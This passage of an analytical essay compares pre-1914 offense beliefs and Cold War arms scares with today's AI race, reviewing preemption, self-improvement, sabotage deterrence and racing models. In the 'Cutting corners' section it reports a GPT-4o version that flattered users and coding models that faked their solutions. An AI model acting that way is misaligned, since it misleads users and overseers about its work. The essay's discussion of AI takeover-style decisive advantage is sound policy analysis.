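Van Evera concluded that war follows the real balance between offense and defense loosely and the perceived balance very closely. The table shows this, but the columns for the real and perceived balance differ in only one row, 1890–1918, the period that inspired the theory. His evidence from Europe that beliefs matter more than reality therefore depends on that row. The row also combines 24 years in which the great powers did not fight one another in Europe with the four years of the First World War. If it were split at 1914, the first part would show a strong belief in attack and very little great-power war.

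The scores are also imprecise. Van Evera calls them his own estimates and says he gave each factor about the weight it has in standard histories, but another scholar could weigh the factors differently. He scores 1856–71 as favoring attack, for instance, because Britain and Russia stood aside while France and then Prussia fought their wars. He thought military conditions in those years favored neither side, since mass armies helped attackers while rifles and railways helped defenders. Fearon measures the balance by the outcomes of wars, which would make the century before 1914 count as favoring offense, whereas Van Evera scores most of it as favoring defense. When Fearon checked the theory against European wars since 1648, he got mixed results.

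Averaging beliefs across countries also hides differences between them. In the late 1930s Hitler thought attack was strong, while leaders in Britain, France and the Soviet Union thought defense was. Van Evera's average for the period is a belief in attack, which none of the powers opposing Hitler held. In his account, their faith in defense made them calmer in a crisis but also less willing to unite against Germany, which gave Hitler his opportunity. Their mistaken belief in defense thus helped cause the Second World War, much as the cult of the offensive may have helped cause the First.

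The details of individual cases are often more convincing than the table. In 1792 France, Austria and Prussia each expected their opponents to collapse quickly. One Prussian leader told his officers, "Do not buy too many horses, the comedy will not last long." The fighting lasted, with interruptions, until 1815. In 1939 both Germany and the Western allies held back from attacking because they doubted they could win decisively. Germany's government, enemies and aims were the same in May 1940, but it attacked then because it had found a plan it thought would work.

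Van Evera also compared countries. Prussia and later Germany, which had exposed borders and tempting opportunities, started the most major wars. Britain and the United States, protected by seas, joined several European wars but by his count started none, though he gives Britain some of the blame for the Crimean War. This fits the theory, but countries that share no land border with their rivals also have fewer quarrels with them.

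In China between 722 and 221 BCE, infantry replaced chariots, states began to conscript their subjects, and the largest armies grew to more than a million men, who could sweep past border forts. Wars became more frequent and much more brutal. Defenders won three great battles between the states of Tsin and Ch'i in 632, 598 and 567 BCE, but at the end of the period the state of Ch'in conquered all the others in nine years. Van Evera measures the growing strength of the offense by the fall in the number of independent states, from about 200 to one. But those states disappeared largely through conquest, so his measure of the cause overlaps with the violence it is supposed to explain. He himself rates this test as weak because historians know too little about the period to rule out other causes.

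The American case is only a little stronger. The United States fought other great powers three times in two centuries, in 1812, 1917 and 1941, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five wars each by Van Evera's count. The United States was also more warlike when it felt exposed, as it did before 1815, and kept a very small army while the British fleet and diplomacy protected it. Democracy and distance from other powers could explain much of the difference in the number of wars, but they explain less well why American policy changed with the country's security, since the distance stayed the same.

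The European test is weaker than Van Evera thinks. He considers it fairly strong because he sees no obvious rival explanation for the rise and fall of warfare, but the French Revolution brought new ideology and ambitions along with its mass army, and nuclear weapons made war more terrible as well as making conquest harder. The three tests moderately support the claim that states fight more when conquest looks easy, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when states wrongly believe it is easy.

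### Counting preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter tested the narrower claim that fear of a first strike is a common cause of war. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

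Reiter counts only wars that were mainly preemptive. Van Evera treats preemption as one motive among several and also looks at individual mobilizations, so he can find it in wars that Reiter would exclude. If Lieber is right that Germany wanted war whatever Russia did, even 1914 belongs on Reiter's list only because of Russia's haste, if it belongs there at all.

Reiter gives political reasons for the small number of preemptive wars. Like Van Evera, he thinks the political penalty for striking first often outweighs the military gain, and he adds that a state that strikes first can lose the support of its allies and its own people. Leaders who see that fear alone could start a war also have a strong reason to reassure the other side. The bargaining model also predicts few preemptive wars because, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes, first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs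 of war. Smaller advantages can still contribute to wars that have other causes, but Reiter's rule would not count those wars as preemptive.

Two of the three attackers, Israel in 1967 and China in Korea, were at least partly right about the value of surprise. Egypt had moved its troops forward in disorder into poorly prepared positions in Sinai, and Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in the first hours. In Korea, General Douglas MacArthur's rush toward the Chinese border threatened China and left his forces badly placed to resist an attack. The 1914 war is therefore the only one of the three in which a greatly exaggerated first-move advantage could have been a main cause.

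Reiter found that three of 67 wars were preemptive, but that share doesn't measure how dangerous such a belief is. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often crises marked by a strong fear of being struck first ended in war, and nobody has a reliable count of those crises. The count would have to include the many Cold War alarms, none of which led to war between the superpowers. Rare wars can also be enormous, and the first on Reiter's list, World War I, killed about nine million soldiers.

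### The German bomb that did not exist

Governments that overestimate a rival's progress can respond by building weapons instead of attacking. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following summer, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many physicists who later worked on the American bomb were refugees who knew how good their former German colleagues were. They assumed Germany had started first and might be ahead.

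The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but it was mistaken from about 1942. The German army gave up control of the uranium project that year because it doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued with small reactor experiments but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Meanwhile, the United States was expanding its own research into an industrial program.

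By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large atomic bomb program. Firm evidence that it did not came in late November, when an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos examined the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in captured Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project had built most of its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and had started its first plutonium reactor at Hanford, Washington. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and had cost about two billion dollars by the end of 1945.

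The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost nobody else did. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The German threat had been the main reason to start the project, but by 1944 the work was well funded and well under way, and the United States was also at war with Japan.

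*Historical Trends on Preemption* calls the Manhattan Project a preemptive race against supposed German efforts. "Preemptive" is a little misleading, because the Allies were already at war with Germany. They did sabotage and then bomb a heavy-water plant in Norway that they thought was part of the German program, but the case can't show whether the same fear would have started a war in peacetime. The years just after the war are more informative. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949, yet proposals for a preventive war against the Soviet Union never got a serious hearing, probably in large part because Americans thought it wrong to start one.

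### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Americans feared that the Soviets could then destroy U.S. bombers on the ground, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

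The missile gap was in America's favor. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful of its first long-range missiles, because they were huge, expensive and slow to prepare, and it was working on better ones. President Eisenhower had doubted the alarming estimates of Soviet strength, but U-2 spy planes had covered too little of the Soviet Union to disprove them. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no gap. Satellite photographs soon gave much better evidence, and in September an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

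In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly said that the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, 96 missiles on six submarines, and about 600 heavy bombers. The buildup continued, and by 1967 the country had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

| | German bomb | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| What people feared | Germany would build a bomb first | The Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s |
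| What was true | Small reactor experiments | A handful of missiles ready to fire |
| When they found the error | November 1944 | February to September 1961 |
| What the United States had by then | Most of the plants needed to make bombs | Dozens of long-range missiles, 96 on submarines, about 600 bombers |

In both cases the rival's secrecy let the error persist for years. Construction continued even after better intelligence had corrected it, because the factories, budgets and military services were still in place and new reasons for the weapons were easy to find.

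### Why most scares end in arming

Britain had a similar scare in 1909, when the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building battleships and might have 17 or even 21 modern capital ships by spring 1912. Germany had nine by then. Britain responded by ordering eight new ships, but it did not attack the German fleet. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such false beliefs lead to war. Together with Reiter's count, though, they suggest that false beliefs about a rival lead to costly arming much more often than to war.

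One reason is that a government afraid of falling behind over several years can respond by spending money, while one afraid of losing two days of mobilization has little time to do anything except mobilize. In the model of two suspicious states, nuclear weapons also raise the level of suspicion at which a state strikes. If war would do 0.25 of damage to each side, a state that believes in a first-move advantage of 0.20 strikes when its suspicion exceeds 20 percent. If a nuclear war would do 2 of damage to each side, four times what each holds at peace, the same state waits until its suspicion exceeds 90 percent.

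The kind of weapon a frightened state builds also matters. Missiles on submarines are very hard to destroy in a first strike, so they reduced the reward for attacking the United States by surprise. Large numbers of accurate land-based missiles could threaten the other side's forces and make it more anxious. The American response to the missile gap included both kinds of weapon.

Arming can also postpone the danger. After Gilpatric revealed how far behind the Soviet Union was, Khrushchev had a stronger motive to find a cheap way to catch up. In 1962 he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to correct the imbalance and partly to protect Cuba from invasion. American leaders considered bombing the missile sites without warning, but Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that this would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. The president chose a naval blockade instead, which gave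 both governments several days to negotiate.

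## Claims that the first to build advanced AI wins

Americans who feared a missile gap overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had. American officials who describe a race with China to build artificial intelligence mostly think their own country is ahead, so their claim is about the benefit of winning, which they expect to be large and lasting.

### What governments and companies claim

The White House stated the official American version of this claim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race." *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the plan's opening claim that whoever builds the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits." The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* says "security" instead of "military." David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI,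 said more bluntly that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power (quoted in Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

President Trump repeated a shorter version throughout 2026. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race," according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins," according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In early December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever wins the superintelligence race wins, as Lenta.ru's *Трамп назвал самое мощное оружие* (2026) reported in Russian. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but Trump may not have meant that. On September 29 he had signed an order to replace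 the official term "artificial intelligence," and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of super intelligence. According to Lenta.ru, American officials now use "superintelligence" for AI in general.

Leading Democrats have made similar claims. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere."

China's latest statements on AI are more about danger than about winning. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The journal did not call for slowing down. A few days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's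 record of the meeting adds little detail. None of these statements is a claim that the first to build advanced AI wins, but a government could believe that without announcing it.

Lobbyists for the American AI industry cite the race with China when they argue against state regulation. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Amodei may still think that being first is valuable. A company can want everyone to slow down because it thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

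Taken literally, Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" can't be false, because he has not explained what counts as winning. Arbel and Tokson point out that the Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. AI development has no such end point. People who make the claim might mean that the leader will keep the world's customers, that its armed forces could defeat anyone else's, or that its AI will improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up.

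### A lasting market lead

Some products tie customers to whichever company grows large first. People join a social network because their friends are on it, so a newcomer with better software may still fail. Economists call this a network effect, and if it applied to AI, it would be a good reason to expect the first leader to stay ahead. If everyone built on American models, American companies would also be in a good position to set technical standards, as the Action Plan predicts.

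Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI. People can change chatbots without leaving friends behind, and customers often switch when a rival is cheaper or more convenient. Being early hasn't protected companies either. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In November 2026 the two leading American companies were nearly level. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz 2026), OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of ability and was three points behind on another.

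A close contest between two American companies is weak evidence about whether the United States will stay ahead of China. Trump said in July that the American lead was substantial (IANS, *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race*, 2026). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models.

The time China took to catch up is easier to measure for a single advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had mastered the same approach, released R1.

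Knowledge about AI also spreads when researchers publish papers or change jobs, and some companies give their models away. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Companies also use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic documented three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would investigate the practice.

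Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, limits a lead but doesn't reverse it. The company can only copy a model that already exists, so it will usually stay a little behind. The leader could stop the copying by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose the sales that made the lead valuable.

Falling costs also make a lead less valuable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a dollar today would cost about 43 cents in four months and 8 cents in a year. Customers who are content with last year's capabilities have little reason to pay the leader's prices. But the leader's costs fall too, and some customers will pay for the newest model. A company that stayed four months ahead for years could therefore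 earn a great deal, even if the price of each model soon fell.

Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips. A few producers have stayed ahead in these fields for decades because a rival needs factories, enormous investment and practical skills that engineers don't write down. AI depends on such chips, so a country that controls the supply may hold a lead that software alone would not give it. This may be the most sensible reading of Trump's remark about microchips.

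Even so, rivals can get hold of advanced chips too. In December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about how the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to Newsday's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026). A shortage of chips has also pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. China may also have an advantage in building the power stations that data centers need.

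So far, companies that were first to reach a new AI ability have not kept the market. A country could more plausibly hold a long lead, but that lead would come more from factories and energy than from reaching any particular kind of AI first.

### A military lead

Better AI could help an army find targets, direct drones and break into enemy computers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called military AI a race in which "speed wins." Being early with a new weapon can help, as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But other countries usually copy a useful weapon. Arbel and Tokson argue that to make a temporary lead permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or force it to submit by threatening annihilation. Trying any of these against China would be extremely dangerous because China has nuclear weapons.

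James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains how first-strike advantages can rule out peace, thinks AI is unlikely to change this. He makes the case in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks at or above human level. The essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Fearon uses "AGI" broadly enough to include both existing systems and superintelligence, so progress since 2025 doesn't by itself make his argument out of date.

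Fearon notes that a nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. America's thousands of extra warheads haven't changed that, and faster economic growth from AGI wouldn't either. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the stakes.

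AGI would therefore have to let a state either destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full.

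Suppose the attacker has to destroy 200 launchers and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it will destroy all 200 only 13 percent of the time. If AGI raised the chance for each launcher to 99.9 percent, the attack would succeed completely 82 percent of the time, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance that at least one launcher survives to fire at the attacker's cities. The attacker also has no good way to find out whether the true figure is 99.9 percent or 99 percent, and Fearon puts great weight on this problem. Better computers can't supply the missing test data, and the defender can make the estimate even less reliable with decoys and random movements.

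A cyberattack might get around this arithmetic, because one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from outside networks and could do so more thoroughly. Disabled communications would also eventually recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

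Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely than a perfect first strike. The other side could build more missiles, add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. A desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance.

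Fearon's argument has limits, several of which he admits. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he regards such powers as fanciful. He also accepts that a state might gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a while, if it could find every intrusion into its own systems and disable the enemy's communications at the same time. That could matter in a fight over Taiwan, where China might try to disable American forces early. The state ahead in AI might also take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent didn't consider vital. And most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's main argument doesn't apply to them.

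Fearon guesses that AGI will favor the defender in conventional war if several countries have it. Attackers still have to cross ground, and better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. Bloch made much the same argument about rifles.

Fearon makes a strong case that a disarming strike would be a terrible gamble, but he doesn't show that it would fail. He also assumes that states will disperse, hide and protect their weapons well enough, which may take them years. I think lasting military dominance over a well-prepared nuclear power is unlikely, but a temporary advantage over other states is plausible. The case for dominance would be stronger if AI began to improve much faster than defenders could respond.

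### AI that improves itself

AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, a small lead could grow. In the extreme case, it could become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

Whether the lead grows depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as capable, it also makes research twice as fast. The next doubling will then take less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much work, and more time if it requires more than twice as much, even though the AI is better. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months, and a follower stays on the same path four months behind the leader.

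| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time the fifth doubling takes | Leader's capability compared with the follower's at the end of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.8 months | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 61 months | 1.05 times |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same four-month lead could matter a lot or hardly at all. In the top row, the leader would be nearly nine times as capable as the follower by the end of the tenth doubling, less than four years after the start. If the pattern continued, capability would become infinite after 48 months, so a shortage of chips or electricity, for example, would have to slow growth before then. The follower could then reach the same limit four months after the leader.

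Writers on AI disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI that could do all remote work or overthrow governments, might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and expected progress to keep accelerating as AI contributed more to it.

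Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. Technologies normally show diminishing returns, and so do the scaling laws of AI, which describe how models improve with more computing power. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. They also expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the main limits, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves.

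The scaling laws are weaker evidence than they seem, because they describe what happens when a laboratory uses more computing power with a given method. AIs that do research might find better methods, as OpenAI's human researchers did with o1. The shortage of hardware is a better objection, because an AI that thinks of experiments very quickly still needs chips to run them. Even this objection is uncertain, since better methods can also get more out of the same chips.

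Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organization RAND advised the United States to preserve its freedom of action because so much about the next phase of AI development is unknown. This advice suggests that RAND considers it an open question whether a small lead would become decisive.

If an American laboratory were using its AI to improve itself, Chinese companies would probably be doing the same. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." But jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than superintelligence. If so, they may put less effort into self-improvement than their American rivals, and the gap between them could widen.

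A follower might also catch up faster than the table assumes, since its own AI could help it copy the leader. If the delay shrank from four months to one as the doubling time fell from 12 months to three, the leader's advantage would stay at about 1.3 times. The leader might try to prevent this by keeping its discoveries secret. Self-improvement would make secrecy easier, because a company that uses its best AI mainly for its own research doesn't have to sell access, so rivals would have fewer answers to copy. Spies could still steal the model, and Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out skilled government hackers.

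Even a very large lead would be decisive only if its holder could use it before the follower caught up. Fearon points out that an idea for a better weapon doesn't become a weapon until people or robots have designed production lines, built it in quantity and learned to use it. Four months is very little time for that. Software doesn't need a factory, so a cyberattack is the most likely way to turn a brief lead into power. Fearon is least certain about cyberattacks, because he does not know whether an AGI could disable an enemy's military communications without warning.

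A decisive strategic advantage is therefore plausible but unproven. It would require research to get easier fast enough for the lead to grow, rivals to fail to copy the results, and the leader to find a way to use its AI to overcome a nuclear deterrent within months.

The armies of 1914 tested their belief in attack within weeks of going to war, but nobody has yet tested the claim about self-improving AI in practice. The leads measured so far come from years when humans still did much of the research, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does nearly all of it. Anyone who now expects rivals always to catch up within a few months is relying on a much shorter record than the officers who expected a short war before 1914, who had a century of mostly short European wars behind them.

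## Does the AI race repeat the 1914 pattern?

A government could act on the claim about self-improving AI long before anyone tests it. The political scientist Karl Mueller starts from this possibility in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe about AI's abilities and rate of improvement than on the reality. Van Evera made much the same argument about the offensive in 1914. The comparison is therefore worth making even though nobody knows whether the AI advantage is real.

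### Windows and the temptation to strike first

German officers in 1914 thought they could beat Russia that year but not in 1917. The AI race would match this if leaders thought they could still stop a rival's AI program but would soon be unable to. Mueller considers this the most likely way for the race to cause a war. A state that expected to fall hopelessly behind might bomb its rival's data centers, sabotage its software or even kill its researchers. A state that got to AGI first might also attack to keep its lead.

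A state's decision to attack a rival's AGI program depends on how bad it believes losing the race would be, whatever AGI would really do to the loser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values its present position at 1 and a nuclear war at 0. It thinks an attack would certainly stop the rival's program but carry a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, so attacking is worth 0.9. If it believes that losing the race would leave it with 0.2, it does better to attack once it puts the chance of losing above 12.5 percent. If it believes that losing would leave it with 0.9, it never does better to attack.

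Defenses help even if the belief stays the same. If the rival protects its program so well that an attack has only a 50 percent chance of working, the state would attack only if it estimated the chance of defeat at more than 23 percent.

There is good evidence that American officials have thought in terms of windows of opportunity. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good. It was using a temporary lead to make the lead last. But it used trade controls, and no government is known to have attacked a rival's AI program to avoid falling behind.

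Chinese leaders might believe their own chance to act is running out. Mueller compares their possible situation to that of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of desperation. He also suggests they might be less concerned, because China could let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy what China wanted to copy.

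Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more worried. He thinks a state might feel compelled to strike if it believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build diplomatic contacts, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage calls such a war preemptive, but it would be preventive unless the rival was also about to attack.

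The nearest equivalent to preemption is what Brundage calls a flash war, in which two countries' automated weapons react to each other so fast that the fighting escalates before any human understands it. The mobilizations of 1914 also set each other off, but the tsar had time to change his mind. A flash war is still hypothetical, and governments could avoid most of the danger by having people decide when to fire.

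### Threatening sabotage

One well-known proposal would use the fear of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival take control of the world through AI. If one state tried, others would sabotage the effort, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Since each state knows this, none should try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

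If the arrangement worked, it would remove the reward for rushing, much as strong fortifications on every frontier would have done in 1914. Data centers are large and hard to move, so rivals could easily threaten them.

Mueller argues that a state losing the race might gladly "trade its rook for an opponent's queen," accepting damage to its own weaker program to cripple the leader's. This makes the laggard's threat believable, which the proposal depends on. But it also means that the leader can't deter sabotage by threatening to do the same in return. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which could lead to a larger war.

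An attacker who expects quiet sabotage to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, but subtler attacks are likely to do less damage. The American AI industry may also be too big to keep vulnerable. It has many private owners and many facilities that could replace one another, so Mueller doubts that the government could easily leave it exposed enough to reassure China, even if American politicians were willing to try.

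The proposal looks most like 1914 in its timing. Sabotage has to come after a rival has clearly made a bid for dominance but before the bid succeeds. If AI improves itself quickly, this period may be short, and nothing marks its start as plainly as the red posters that announced mobilization in 1914. A government that relied on sabotage would have reason to strike early, on uncertain evidence, while the country in the lead would have reason to hide its progress and disperse its computers. The proposal is safest if AI progresses slowly and visibly, but sabotage is also least necessary in that case.

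### Cutting corners

Racing can be dangerous even if nobody attacks. Brundage argues that competition makes AI companies careless. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held back new models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better methods may explain part of the change. But better methods should also have led companies to fix more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and companies sold coding models that sometimes faked their solutions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

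*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

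A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That would give the follower nearly a 20 percent chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the follower can no longer gain by undercutting it, and accept a 70 percent chance of disaster. If *e* were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by *e*.

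The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, using the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum skill μ | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The model assumes how much speed a team gains by giving up safety, so these results are not forecasts. But they show how a false belief could be dangerous even if nobody plans an attack. Enmity in the model includes how much a team thinks it would suffer if its rival won. Suppose two governments know each other's progress, and each thinks defeat would be as bad as a disaster, when it would be only a tenth as bad. They act as if *e* were 1 and face a 67 percent chance of disaster instead of 10 percent. A mistaken belief in decisive first-move advantage has the same kind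 of effect here as in 1914, but the harm comes from the machine that the winner builds.

The paper's most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In the bottom row, the risk rises from 0 to 33 to 42 percent as the teams learn more. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, but two teams that know they are nearly level can see that cutting a few corners could decide it. Knowledge of the rival can also reduce the risk, as the top row shows, because a clear leader can take its time when enmity is low.

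### Would more openness help?

The result that secrecy can make a race safer conflicts with the view that secrecy was the main danger in 1914, but it depends partly on the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume instead that luck also affects who wins. In their model, a performance lead of 0.2 might give a state a 55 percent chance of winning if luck matters a great deal and a 98 percent chance if it hardly matters. They find that it is usually safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when they learn they are close. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

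Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Better information might have prevented the race to build it.

In both models, states choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop this assumption in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which describes two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, both may continue until disaster, because neither can count on its rival to notice in time that it has stopped and do the same. Low trust has a similar effect, since racing to disaster can be the only equilibrium if each firm thinks the other may be the kind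 that never stops.

A partial improvement in monitoring between AI firms can make an early stop harder to arrange, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has less to lose by waiting for the rival to go first.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems from each other for a while, because the longer a system stays hidden, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. General staffs worried about secret mobilization for the same reason, although the delays they worried about lasted days. The parallel applies to AI companies because they do have internal models that are more advanced than the ones they sell.

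Firms in 2026 watch each other constantly and can change course, so the later models fit them better than Armstrong's does. Those models moderately support openness, provided it is quick and reliable and the firms have some trust in each other.

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can't judge how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. She cites the early Cold War, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants a faster race, which would shorten this period, and more openness during it. Published test results, and records of how much computing power and electricity each country uses, would let rivals follow each other's progress without seeing the underlying code. Kreps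 also hopes that AGI would help governments foresee how an opponent will react in a crisis.

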